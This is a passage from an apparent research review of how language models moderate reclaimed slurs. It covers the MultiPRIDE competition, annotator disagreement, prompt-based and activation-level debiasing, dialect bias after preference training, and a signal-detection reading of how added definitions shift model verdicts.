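A platform rarely knows an author's identity in the way that the identity prompt assumes, but it usually has the author's profile. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes MultiPRIDE, a competition on detecting reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs that tested whether profiles help. The organisers collected 4,983 posts in Italian, Spanish and English, and five native speakers judged whether each post used a term in a reclaimed way. Nineteen teams took part. In the first task,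 their systems saw only the post. In the second, which covered Italian and Spanish, they also saw the author's profile biography.

Adding biographies lowered the score in 15 of the 24 comparisons, including those for the organisers' own baseline systems. The organisers had expected biographies to help, because reclamation depends heavily on the writer. The score was the average of the F1 for reclaimed posts and the F1 for non-reclaimed posts. The largest gain was about 0.03 and the largest loss about 0.15. Two teams whose scores dropped sharply said the biographies diluted the clues in the post, because they often contained only generic text such as "Music lover" or the name of a city.

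The result doesn't show that identity is irrelevant. An uninformative biography only adds text that the model can misinterpret. The Italian posts also left little room for improvement, since the best system scored 0.90 without biographies. Much of that score may have come from vocabulary. Some spellings of one Italian slur occurred only in reclaimed posts in the test set, while 451 of the 456 posts with the word "trans" were not reclaimed. The organisers had also searched for posts with words such as "pride" and "rainbow", so the text often contained a clue that an ordinary post would lack.

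Most of the teams trained small models on the organisers' examples, but the Mexican team Avahi prompted Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, with information about reclaimed terms. It won the English task with a score of 0.64. With biographies, Avahi's score rose by 0.01 in Italian and fell by 0.01 in Spanish. These results are the closest this competition comes to testing the effect of identity information in a recent model's prompt.

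### Guessed and false identities

If a biography does not state the author's identity, a platform could try to infer it. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) did this for the competition in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*. They used a large language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to label whether each author seemed to belong to or side with the LGBTQ+ community, based on the post and biography. They then trained a smaller model on these labels and combined it with one trained to recognise reclaimed slurs.

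The extra model did not help. In their own tests, the combined system scored 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, while a simpler system that read the same posts and biographies scored 0.90 and 0.67. The differences were small enough to be due to chance. One likely reason is that affiliation only loosely predicts reclamation. DeepSeek linked about 40% of the posts' authors to the community, but only 19% of the Italian posts and 15% of the Spanish ones were reclaimed. People in the community also use these words neutrally, or to criticise one another.

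Guessing who is speaking carries risks even when the guesses are correct. Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge risks to privacy and consent, and the risk of stereotyping or misclassifying people. They used the guesses only to train the system and published no results about individuals. A platform running such a system would still process signals of its users' likely sexuality with every post, and in some countries a leak of that information could endanger people. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, reject predicting author identity altogether because it supports surveillance. Their position is easy to accept because these predictions have so far brought no benefit.

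Asking users to state their identity avoids guessing, but users can lie. If a platform excused every slur from a self-declared member of the targeted group, harassers would declare themselves members. The definition that Dorn and colleagues used would be especially easy to exploit, because it exempts members from most of its criteria. A safer policy would treat a stated identity as a reason to read an ambiguous post charitably, but would still forbid users from attacking someone with a slur, whatever identity they state.

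This safeguard depends on the model checking both conditions. A sentence stating that the author belongs to the group could easily mislead the model, as matching phrases misled the models Zhang and colleagues tested.

Often the post itself gives the model enough information. Meta's *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance* (2025) describes an Instagram user who posted a video of their own drag act and used a form of the f-slur for themselves in the caption. Meta removed the post, then restored it after the Oversight Board raised the case. The caption made clear that the performer was talking about themselves, so adding their identity to a prompt would have given a model little new information.

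### When members of the group disagree

The argument so far depends on there being a correct verdict once the author's identity is known. Chance and colleagues tested this by asking members of the affected groups. They collected 100 posts for each of three slurs: the f-word (a slur for gay men), the n-word and the b-word (a slur for women). They recruited through organisations for Black, queer and female researchers in AI, and 21 people annotated posts for a slur that targets a group they belong to. Each slur had between six and nine annotators, who answered seven questions about every post, including what kind of reclamation it showed, whether it was derogatory, whom it targeted, and whether a moderation model should report it as hate speech if the author was in-group or out-group.

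To measure how far the annotators agreed, the team used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement in the data with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. For example, if pairs of annotators disagreed 40% of the time but would disagree 50% of the time by chance, alpha would be 0.2. Researchers usually regard 0.8 as high. Across the seven questions, alpha averaged 0.15 for the f-word, 0.06 for the n-word and 0.21 for the b-word.

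Specifying the author's identity did not bring the annotators much closer together. When they assumed an in-group author, alpha for the decision to report a post was between 0.17 and 0.20 for all three slurs. When they assumed an out-group author, it was about 0.25 for the f-word and b-word, and −0.06 for the n-word. Alpha can be close to zero even when nearly everybody gives the same answer to nearly every post, because chance alone would then produce a lot of agreement, so the n-word figure may not mean that people often disagreed. A near-unanimous wish to report outsiders is plausible, since both of the people interviewed about the n-word thought that only Black people should use it.

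Jeshion's distinction was also hard to apply to single posts. For each slur, all the annotators agreed on how to classify its use in only 3% to 7% of the posts, and in almost all of these they agreed that the slur was not reclaimed. Some said they could not tell pride from camaraderie in a short text. Jeshion's theory suggests that identity should matter less for pride reclamation, since outsiders may eventually use such words. However, the annotators were more likely to change their decision based on the author's identity when they saw a slur as an expression of pride. With so few posts, this result was not statistically significant. It also need not contradict her theory, because a word that outsiders may use in general can still sound wrong from them in a particular post.

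Interviews with seven of the annotators showed some reasons for the disagreement. One trans participant did not reclaim the f-word because they thought it belonged to cisgender gay men and so considered themselves out-group for it. A prompt that described this person as "an LGBTQ+ author" would count them as in-group for the word, against their own view. Some posts contain slurs for several groups, so the same author may be in-group for one word and out-group for another. Differences in cultural knowledge also led two readers to disagree about a tweet that mentioned a "lemonade moment", which one took as a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought was nonsense.

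Despite this disagreement, the data support the claim that leaving out the author's identity is not neutral. Chance and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with the share of annotators who would report each post. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.42 when annotators assumed the author was Black and 0.14 when they assumed the author was an outsider. Perspective in effect scored every use of the word as if an outsider had written it. For the f-word, however, the two gaps were nearly equal, and for the b-word Perspective's scores were slightly closer to the judgements about in-group authors.

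### One correct answer or several

Researchers usually turn several people's judgements into one correct answer by majority vote. If four of six annotators would report a post, "report" becomes the correct answer, and a test marks a model wrong if it agrees with the other two. When such splits are common, part of a model's error rate reflects disagreement among the annotators themselves. Chance and colleagues want researchers to treat these disagreements as information. A test could, for instance, ask a model to predict what share of annotators would report a post, and deduct marks for high confidence when the annotators were evenly split.

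Annotators can agree on reclaimed slurs, despite the low agreement in this study. Dorn and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, a similar statistic for pairs of annotators, and found 0.80 for in-group authors and 0.60 for out-group authors. They gave annotators a detailed definition of harm and removed 88 texts on which two annotators gave opposite answers. Chance and colleagues did not train annotators and asked what each one personally wanted a moderation model to do. In *MultiPRIDE*, where all annotators answered the same question about reclaimed use, alpha was 0.60 for the Italian posts, 0.30 for the Spanish and 0.16 for the English.

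A written policy can therefore create a correct answer where personal opinions differ, and a platform needs such a policy to treat users consistently. But the answer is correct only under that policy, and many members of the group may still reject it. Someone also has to decide which members' view the policy should adopt, and adding the author's identity to the prompt doesn't settle that.

### Sending these cases to people

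In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight newer models on the same 300 posts. They propose that software decide only the kinds of cases in which the speaker's identity doesn't affect the meaning, and that people review the rest. Members of the affected communities would help write the policy itself as part of governing the platform, which Chance and Chang distinguish from pasting a community's definitions into a prompt.

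Human review answers some of the objections to identity prompts. A reviewer can check the replies to see whether the recipient of a remark laughed or objected, and can ask the author what they meant. The platform does not need to record anyone's race or sexuality for this. But a reviewer from outside the group may know no more than the model, and with agreement as low as in the *IYKYK* study, the verdict of a single reviewer from the group depends heavily on who is on duty. A small panel would be fairer but cost several times as much.

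Letting the wider community vote also has problems. One of Chance and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that systems such as community notes, in which users add corrections to posts, can spread false claims if enough users agree with them. Another wondered how far anyone could trust one person's assessment of harm, since removing a post might also hurt people who use the n-word in a friendly way. Readers could instead choose for themselves, with a switch that hides all posts containing the word, but this would hide reclaimed uses along with abuse.

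Appeals already provide a kind of human review, but they help only users who bring them, and by the time an appeal succeeds the conversation may be over. In 2026 the Oversight Board overturned Meta's removal of a Brazilian post that honoured lesbian relationships and contained a slur that LGBTQ+ people in Brazil have reclaimed. According to The Advocate, the Board wrote that the case showed Meta's "repeated errors" in applying its exception for slurs that people use for themselves.

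Review before removal would reach more people, but the platform would first have to identify which posts to review. It could run the model twice on each post that contains a slur, once with an in-group author in the prompt and once with an out-group author, and send the post to a reviewer if the two verdicts differ. This would require no information about the real author, but it would work only with a model that responds properly to the author's identity. GPT-3.5 flagged many harmless posts even when the prompt identified the author as a member of the group. A model like that would often return "hateful" both times, so the post would not reach a reviewer.

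## The view that bias has to be removed inside the model

A model may flag a harmless post even when the prompt says the author belongs to the group. One possible explanation is that the bias is in the model's weights, which a prompt doesn't change. Weights are the billions of internal numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. In the process, the model learns associations from that text, including those between groups and stereotypes. People who hold this view therefore want developers to change the weights, or the signals that pass through the model while it works.

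Most of their evidence comes from hiring decisions and tests of stereotypes, not from moderation.

### Telling a model not to discriminate

The obvious alternative is to tell the model to ignore identity, and in 2023 this seemed to work. For *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) had a language model write 70 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, issue a visa or allow an online comment. "Yes" was always the favourable answer. They filled in each decision with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which made 9,450 questions, and recorded the probability that Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model, assigned to "yes".

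They compared each group with a baseline, a 60-year-old white man:

discrimination score = log odds of "yes" for the group − log odds of "yes" for the baseline

The log odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). If the baseline man has a 50% probability of getting a "yes", a score of 1 means that the other group has a 73% probability. Without any instruction, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavoured older people.

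Telling the model that the law forbids considering protected characteristics worked especially well. So did telling it that the profile included them only because of a technical quirk, and asking it to decide as if they had been removed. Both instructions lowered the average score to about 0.15, which would raise a probability of 50% to about 54%. The new decisions also correlated with the old ones at about 0.92. This matters because a model that answers "yes" to everybody has no bias either, but is useless. Tamkin and colleagues warned that real decisions often involve longer documents, such as résumés, and that different wording might change the results.

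### The same stereotypes after prompting

In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) examined whether a model's biases remain when a prompt gives it a task. They used WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun, such as "The doctor asked the nurse how her day was." The model has to identify which person the pronoun refers to. The grammar allows only one answer in half of the sentences and both answers in the rest.

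For each of 40 occupations, the team calculated a selection bias:

selection bias = how often the model picks the occupation when the pronoun is male − how often it picks it when the pronoun is female

If a model picks "doctor" in 80% of the sentences with a male pronoun and 50% of those with a female one, the selection bias for doctors is 30 percentage points. The aggregate bias is the average size of these differences, ignoring whether they favour men or women.

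The team measured the biases of four models (Llama 3 in two sizes, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B) twice, first by looking at which words each model predicted next in plain text, and then by asking it a multiple-choice question. Across the 40 occupations, the correlation between the two sets of biases was at least 0.94 in every model, so the occupations a model associated with men before the prompt were almost always the ones it associated with men afterwards.

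But bias can shrink while the correlation stays high. If a prompt halved the bias of every occupation, the correlation would be exactly 1. Something close to this happened with Llama 3 70B. When it received an ordinary question that didn't mention fairness, its aggregate bias fell by more than half, from 21.96% to 9.88%. The correlation was 0.94, so the remaining bias followed the same stereotypes. Falcon 40B's bias fell much less, from 29.46% to 28.23%.

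Sivakumar and colleagues then tried prompts designed to reduce bias. The zero-shot results they printed for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B (those without solved examples) are identical in every column, probably because of a copying error, so the other two models are a safer guide:

| Prompt | Llama 3 70B, aggregate bias | Llama 3 70B, correlation | Falcon 40B, aggregate bias | Falcon 40B, correlation |
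|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 9.88% | 0.94 | 28.23% | 0.97 |
| Question with three solved examples | 11.18% | 0.94 | 27.07% | 0.95 |
| Instruction to be fair | 11.81% | 0.94 | 29.72% | 0.98 |
| Instruction to be fair, with three solved examples | 9.71% | 0.92 | 26.94% | 0.95 |
| Baseline for the two self-debiasing prompts | 12.69% | 0.95 | 32.31% | 0.97 |
| Self-debiasing by explaining | 9.04% | 0.92 | 30.89% | 0.97 |
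| Self-debiasing by answering again | 10.62% | 0.95 | 29.58% | 0.97 |
| Instruction, then review of the answer | no usable answers | – | 31.83% | 0.98 |
| Assigned role, then review of the answer | 9.85% | 0.92 | 29.97% | 0.97 |
| Neutral placeholders first | 5.98% | 0.88 | 17.98% | 0.93 |
| Reversed stereotypes ("all") | 28.96% | −0.80 | 15.48% | 0.87 |
| Reversed stereotypes ("most") | 18.12% | −0.74 | 12.27% | 0.58 |

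Without solved examples, the instruction to be fair slightly increased both models' bias. The prompt that first replaced words with neutral placeholders and then asked the question in its original form cut both models' bias by more than a third, but Falcon's accuracy on the sentences with only one possible answer fell from 93% to 77%.

The last two prompts contained false claims, for example that all (or most) flutists are men and all (or most) drummers are women. They reduced Falcon's bias, but in Llama 3 70B they reversed the stereotypes, and the "all" version made the model more biased than it was before any prompt. A platform could overcorrect in the same way if it tried to reduce over-flagging by telling a model that posts about some group are usually harmless.

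For characteristics other than gender, the team tested Llama 3 8B on BBQ-lite, a version of the BBQ questions, and used a different bias score. The correlations ranged from 0.42 for nationality to 0.99 for socio-economic status. The highest correlations are weaker evidence than they look. For age, the team compared only two classes, old and not old, over five random runs, so a correlation of 0.98 shows little more than that the model kept favouring the same class. The debiasing prompts again had mixed effects. Giving the model a role and having it review its answer lowered the correlation for sexual orientation from 0.47 to 0.02, but also lowered accuracy from 92% to 54%.

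The evidence therefore suggests that prompts can shrink a bias considerably in some models, but that prompts asking for fairness don't do so reliably. The bias that remains tends to be in the same direction as before. People sometimes draw a stronger conclusion than this evidence supports.

### Do models recognise bias?

An instruction to avoid bias can only work if the model can tell what is biased. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can do this by showing them a BBQ question with an answer and asking whether the answer was biased. In some cases the answer followed from the accompanying text and so was unbiased. Llama2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, still called more than 90% of these cases biased. Yang and colleagues suspect that the models react to sensitive keywords. If so, this is the same mistake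 as flagging a harmless post because it names a minority.

They also found that debiasing prompts made models avoid answering. One prompt raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 36% to 90% on questions where the text gave too little information and "unknown" was the correct answer. On questions that the text did answer, the same prompt lowered its accuracy from 77% to 17%, because the model now answered "unknown" 77% of the time. GPT-3.5 did better, but a prompt that made it reason step by step still lowered its accuracy on these questions from 89% to 71%.

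The usual bias score for BBQ hides this problem. It counts how many of a model's answers fit a stereotype but leaves out "unknown" answers, so a model that almost always answers "unknown" can appear to have improved. A moderation model that has to choose between "hateful" and "acceptable" can't abstain, so the same caution might make it flag more or fewer posts about minorities. Measuring the gap between groups wouldn't show whether its judgement had improved.

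### Hiring tests with realistic detail

The strongest evidence against relying on fairness instructions comes from hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) told models to decide which job candidates to interview. They used short scenarios adapted from Tamkin and colleagues, as well as 111 real information technology résumés in which they changed only the candidate's name to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a brief reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles.

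In the simple version of the test, the instructions against bias kept racial gaps in the four open models below 2 percentage points. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%. With the same instructions against bias, gaps in interview rates now reached up to 12%. Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2% to 11%. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, leading commercial models at the time, showed racial gaps of 6% to 9% when given Meta's company description and limited to "yes" or "no" answers.

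Every gap favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The gap stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks deleted the phrases praising diversity from Meta's description, so those phrases do not seem to explain it. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers added the top-10% rule. The written reasons never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent identity, so reading the reasons alone would not have revealed the bias.

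All of these models have successors, so the exact gaps are out of date, but platforms that use language models for moderation could face the same problem. Their prompts may contain pages of policy, examples and details about a conversation, and a fairness instruction that works in a short test prompt may fail in the long one. Platforms would have to test the complete prompt and retest it after each change.

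### Editing a model while it works

Karvonen and Marks then left the prompts alone and edited the models' activations, the lists of numbers that represent the text at each layer of a model. Researchers have found that a concept often corresponds to a direction among these numbers. Moving an activation along a "race" direction, for example, makes the model treat the text as if it concerned a Black person instead of a white one, or the reverse. The method, affine concept editing, removes the difference between the groups along such a direction. At each layer it works as follows:

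1. Run the model on texts about the two groups, for example with typically white and typically Black names, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages **r₊** and **r₋**.
2. Subtract one average from the other, and divide each number in the result by how much that number normally varies. Rescale the result to length 1. This gives the direction **u**.
3. Calculate how far each group's average lies along this direction, and take the midpoint: *b* = ½(**r₊**·**u** + **r₋**·**u**).
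4. Whenever the model processes a new text, replace each activation **v** with **v′** = **v** − (**v**·**u** − *b*)**u**.

The dot product **v**·**u** measures how far **v** lies along **u**. If the averages for the two groups lie at 5 and 1, the midpoint is 3, and activations at 4.5 and 1.2 both move to 3. The parts of each activation at right angles to **u** stay the same. The researchers subtracted one such term for race and another for gender, at every layer and every position in the text.

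Setting the value to the midpoint has an advantage over setting it to zero. In early trials, zeroing left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers, perhaps because it pushed their activations far outside the normal range.

With the edit, the gaps in all four open models were typically below 1% and always below 2.5%, even with the realistic details. Karvonen and Marks had calculated the directions from the short artificial scenarios of Tamkin and colleagues, so the edit also worked on texts quite unlike those used to build it. It even reduced bias when the résumé had no revealing name and the only clue to race was membership of an alumni network at a historically Black college, such as Howard or Morehouse. That is encouraging for moderation, where a dialect or a casual remark often reveals who is writing.

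The edit slightly reduced the models' general ability. On MMLU, an exam covering many school and university subjects, Mistral Small 24B lost 0.1 points and Gemma 3 12B lost 3.7. Where the models had shown no bias before the edit, the share of candidates they accepted changed by at most 1.8%.

A platform would have more work to do than Karvonen and Marks, who covered two races and two genders. A hate speech policy also protects religions, disabilities, nationalities and castes, and each might need its own direction. The platform would also need access to the model's activations, which it has if it runs an open model itself. If it sends posts to a commercial model over the internet, only the company that owns the model could make the edit.

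The result also depends on which part of the model researchers edit. Sivakumar and colleagues tried a simpler edit on Mistral 7B's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words the model draws on. Replacing the output of the ten most biased heads with an average lowered the aggregate bias from 34% to 27%, but doing the same with twenty heads lowered it only to 31%.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, look for individual neurons (single numbers within an activation) that contribute to bias. They search for words that make a model guess a person's group with unusual confidence, such as "nurturing" for gender. They then estimate how much each neuron in the input to the model's last layer contributes to the biased guesses, and hold the neurons that contribute most at a constant value. In a second version of the method, they look for neurons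 that make the model's output differ when the text names different groups.

On a fill-in-the-blank form of WinoBias, Llama 3.1 8B chose the stereotyped pronoun 25 percentage points more often than the other one. The second version of the edit cut this gap to 1 point, while the best debiasing prompt cut it to 16 and another prompt raised it to 71. The results on BBQ were more mixed. With the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, putting a debiasing instruction before the question gave slightly higher average accuracy than the better version of the edit (75.9% against 75.2%). The instruction made the model much better at answering "unknown" when the text was unclear, but its accuracy on clear questions fell from 85% to 69%, compared with 82% under the edit.

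### Training on human preferences

Developers rarely edit activations. They more often try to improve a model's behaviour through preference training, in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. This training has done little to reduce bias against African American English, even though it changes the model's weights and so might seem to be what critics of prompting are asking for.

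Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave models texts in African American English and in standard American English, and asked what the speaker was like. Some of the texts came in pairs with the same meaning. In one pair, the texts began "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". These prompts never mentioned race, but the team also asked the models directly about Black people. They judged the adjectives each model chose using ratings from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

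They compared GPT-3, which had no training on human feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5, which did. When the question named Black people, the average rating of the adjectives rose from 0.22 to 1.05. When only the dialect suggested the speaker's race, the average went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change small enough to be due to chance. A developer who tested only questions that named the group would have concluded that the training had solved the problem. The two models may differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the feedback.

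Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, dealt with that weakness by doing the training themselves. They applied three methods of preference training to Llama 3 8B, using a dataset in which people had marked the more helpful or less harmful of two answers. Before and after training, they measured how strongly the model associated each personality trait with the dialect. For texts with matching meanings, the score was:

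association = average of ln(P(trait | text in African American English) ÷ P(trait | same text in standard English))

A positive score means that the model associates a trait more with African American English than with standard English. At first, Llama 3 8B associated both very good and very bad traits with African American English, and neutral ones with standard English. None of the three methods changed this pattern much. With one of them, DPO, the average score rose by 0.175, making the average trait about 19% more likely for African American English relative to standard English. But the scores for good and bad traits rose by similar amounts, so the model still treated the two dialects differently. When the team first trained the model to follow instructions, as developers usually do, the average score rose by only 0.053.

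More exposure to the dialect did not solve the problem either. Barnhart and colleagues had GPT-3.5 translate 74,806 of the training examples into African American English, and the original pattern persisted. Meta's own Llama 3 Instruct, which went through far more training than the team could provide, came closer to an even pattern but had a different bias, associating most traits with standard English. Sivakumar and colleagues found that gender stereotypes also persisted. The version of Falcon 40B trained to follow instructions had an aggregate bias of 29.5%, compared with 30.9% for the original, and the two versions' biases correlated at 0.98.

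Training might still be able to remove dialect bias. The preference data was about harmful answers in general, and Hofmann and colleagues point out that common datasets of this kind contain no examples that teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. Translating a conversation into the dialect doesn't teach this either, because nothing in the data shows that both versions deserve the same response. Barnhart and colleagues also trained only a small set of added weights, to save computing power. Dixon and colleagues reduced their classifier's bias by adding harmless passages chosen to correct a particular association. The equivalent for a guard model would be pairs of posts in two dialects with the same correct verdict. Neither dialect study tried this or measured whether a model flags posts.

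### When the verdict should depend on identity

An employer should make the same decision whatever the candidate's race, so erasing race from the model's activations can only help, apart from a small loss of general ability. In content moderation, the same edit would help with the two posts about the late bus.

Reclaimed slurs are different, because a model that applies the exception for them often has to compare the author's identity with the target's. Affine concept editing works at every position in the text, so it pushes both identities towards the same midpoint. If it removed all information about race, the model could no longer tell the two "Love you, my n-word" posts apart.

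Lin and colleagues build this problem into their definition of success. They want a model's output to stay approximately the same when only the group in the prompt changes:

P(output | prompt with group *d*) ≈ P(output | prompt with group *d′*)

For the bus posts, this is exactly what the policy requires. For the slur posts, it rules out the correct pair of verdicts.

Common tests of fairness wouldn't reveal the damage. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 sets of test questions for bias in language models and found that 32 of them give better scores to models that treat all groups alike. They wrote new questions, half of which call for a distinction between groups. In one of these, the model must choose whether a Lakota tribal member or a white American should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party. They count the white American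 as the correct answer, reasoning that the headdress has a special meaning for the Lakota. As with reclaimed slurs, the same act is acceptable from an insider but not from an outsider.

Wang and colleagues use two measures:

difference awareness = correct distinctions ÷ all questions that call for a distinction

contextual awareness = correct distinctions ÷ (correct distinctions + distinctions drawn where groups should be treated alike)

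In the earlier example of 100 slur pairs and 100 bus pairs, Model B changed its verdict in all the slur pairs and none of the bus pairs, so it scores 1 on both measures. Model A changed its verdict in half of each, so it scores 0.5 on both if all its changes in the slur pairs were in the right direction. A model with identity completely erased never changes its verdict, so it would look perfect in a test that contained only bus pairs, but its difference awareness is 0.

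Prompts that ask a model to correct its own bias carry the same risk, since Wang and colleagues found that they can make the model worse at recognising differences that matter. The objection therefore applies to any method that aims at equal treatment everywhere, whether it changes the prompt or the model.

*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on internal edits. The researchers gave models the same question twice, labelled first as one where group differences mattered and then as one where they did not, and noted which neurons responded most strongly to the change. They then switched off the neurons linked to recognising differences. On questions about affirmative action, difference awareness fell by 17% on average, much more than when they switched off the same number of random neurons. So an edit can remove sensitivity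 that people want. But the team chose neurons that supported this ability, whereas Karvonen and Marks removed directions for race and gender. Removing those directions might harm the ability less, or more.

The same experiments also gave some support to prompting. The team suggests that models often recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule. They had models first decide whether group membership should matter, then answer the question. Across ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, and four sets of questions, this gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 comparisons. A moderation prompt could similarly have the model decide whether the policy makes the author's identity relevant before it gives a verdict. This might not be enough, because correctly telling a model whether group membership mattered did not always improve its final decision.

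Nobody appears to have published a test of identity erasure on reclaimed slurs. Chance and Chang compared prompts without changing the models' internals. Researchers could run such a test with the texts that Dorn and colleagues wrote. They would present each text to an open model with an in-group author and then with an out-group author, and compare the model's verdicts with and without the erasure. They would also need harmless posts without slurs, to check that the erasure still removes the unwanted differences.

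The result is hard to predict, because an edit to one direction may leave traces of identity elsewhere in the activations. A model might also still understand the identity prompt that Dorn and colleagues used after an edit that erased the concepts of race and sexuality, since the prompt names neither and says only that "an ingroup member" wrote the post. If it did, a platform could hide which group an author belongs to and still tell the model that the author is a member of the group the slur names.

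A simpler compromise would be to switch the edit off for posts that contain a slur. This is possible because affine concept editing acts only while the model runs and doesn't change its weights. But the edit would then not protect in-group authors on the posts where models have over-flagged them most.

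## Whether added definitions improve judgement or only move the threshold

When a platform adds a definition to its prompt and the model then flags fewer harmless posts, the model may have become better at telling harmless posts from hateful ones, or it may now flag fewer posts of every kind. Accuracy and F1 can rise in both cases, so telling them apart requires both the share of hateful posts the model flags and the share of harmless posts it flags.

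### Threshold and separation

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study uncertain decisions, divides a verdict into two steps. The model gauges how much evidence of harm a post contains, then flags the post if that amount exceeds a threshold. Hateful posts contain more evidence on average than other posts, but the amounts overlap, so every threshold produces some mistakes. The standard version assumes that the evidence for each kind of post follows a bell curve and that both curves have the same width.

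The share of hateful posts that the model flags is its hit rate, and the share of acceptable posts that it flags is its false alarm rate. Two formulas turn these rates into separation (d′) and threshold (c):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. If d′ is 0, the model cannot tell the two kinds of post apart. A negative c means the model flags posts readily, and a positive c means it flags them only on strong evidence.

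Suppose a model flags 80% of hateful posts and 60% of acceptable ones. The z values are 0.84 and 0.25, so d′ is 0.59 and c is −0.55. The platform then adds a definition of reclaimed use, and the model flags 60% of hateful posts and 36% of acceptable ones. Now d′ is 0.61 and c is 0.05. The share of acceptable posts flagged has fallen by 24 percentage points, but mostly because the model needs more evidence to flag any post. It is hardly any better at telling hateful posts from acceptable ones. If it had still flagged 80% of hateful posts but only 36% of acceptable ones, d′ would have doubled to 1.20.

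A platform may still prefer the higher threshold because it wrongly removes fewer posts. But it also lets through twice as much hate, and the usual scores can rise despite this. If 59% of the posts are acceptable, accuracy in this example rises from 56% to 62%, and the F1 for acceptable posts rises from 0.52 to 0.67.

An early study, *Don't Go To Extremes* (2024), reports that two open models, LLaMA 2 7B and Mixtral, flagged many harmless statements that mentioned sensitive groups or topics, and that how often they did so varied with the prompt. It compared the share of harmful statements that were flagged with the share of flags that were correct. That comparison can reveal over-flagging, but it can't show whether a prompt that reduces over-flagging also makes the model better at telling harmful statements from harmless ones.

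Dragomir's published figures for Llama 3 8B are enough to calculate d′ and c. With the basic definition, the model flagged 97% of hateful sentences and 43% of acceptable ones, giving a d′ of 2.06 and a c of −0.85. With the definition modelled on Reddit's policy, it flagged 94% and 32%, giving a d′ of 2.02 and a c of −0.54. The Reddit-based definition, which did best on reclaimed slurs, therefore left overall separation (d′) about the same.

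With the definition added, the share of reclaimed slurs that Llama wrongly flagged fell from 62% to 35%. A threshold shift large enough to explain the lost hits would have lowered it only to about 50%. So the definition seems to have improved the model's judgement of these sentences, although the overall d′ doesn't show it.

### Eight models and three slurs

Chance and Chang tested how added definitions affect models' judgements of reclaimed slurs. They used four general models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and WildChat, a small model based on Llama) and four moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Google's ShieldGemma, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and AllenAI's WildGuard), with Perspective as an older comparison. The 300 posts came from the IYKYK study. They treated the annotators' majority view as the correct answer for each post, combining pride and insular reclamation into one "reclaimed"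 label and labelling everything else "derogatory".

With the plain prompt, the models had to choose one of these labels without being given definitions. The steered prompt defined both. Chance and Chang ran Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard only once because they consider both models impossible to steer with a prompt. That is debatable for Llama Guard, which Hartmann and colleagues describe as accepting a definition of harm in the prompt.

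The systems' agreement with the annotators was low. Across all three slurs, Cohen's kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For the n-word, every system scored below 0 except Llama 3, which scored 0.04. The annotators often disagreed with one another, so even a very good model could not have come close to 1. But they labelled about 59% of the posts reclaimed, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation were more accurate than that, and only with the steered prompt.

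WildGuard had the lowest accuracy, 0.37. It flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one. This is only weak evidence of how well it does its intended job, checking requests to chatbots. Llama Guard 3 also flagged most reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word, and usually put reclaimed and derogatory posts in the same category, hate.

Steering raised F1 for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, and lowered it for Llama 3 and WildChat. The result for Omni-Moderation is hard to interpret because Chance and Chang describe it as a system that returns scores, but also report labels and explanations it generated.

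They also counted how many of the changed labels were correct. For Gemma 2, more than half of the changes were corrections for every slur, while for Llama 3 and WildChat most were new mistakes. Chance and Chang treat 50% as the level expected by chance. That is too low for a model that mostly changes labels from "derogatory" to "reclaimed". Even if it chose which posts to relabel at random, about 59% of its changes would be correct, because 59% of the posts are reclaimed. Gemma 2 may be such a model, since it almost never answered "reclaimed" in one of the two conditions.

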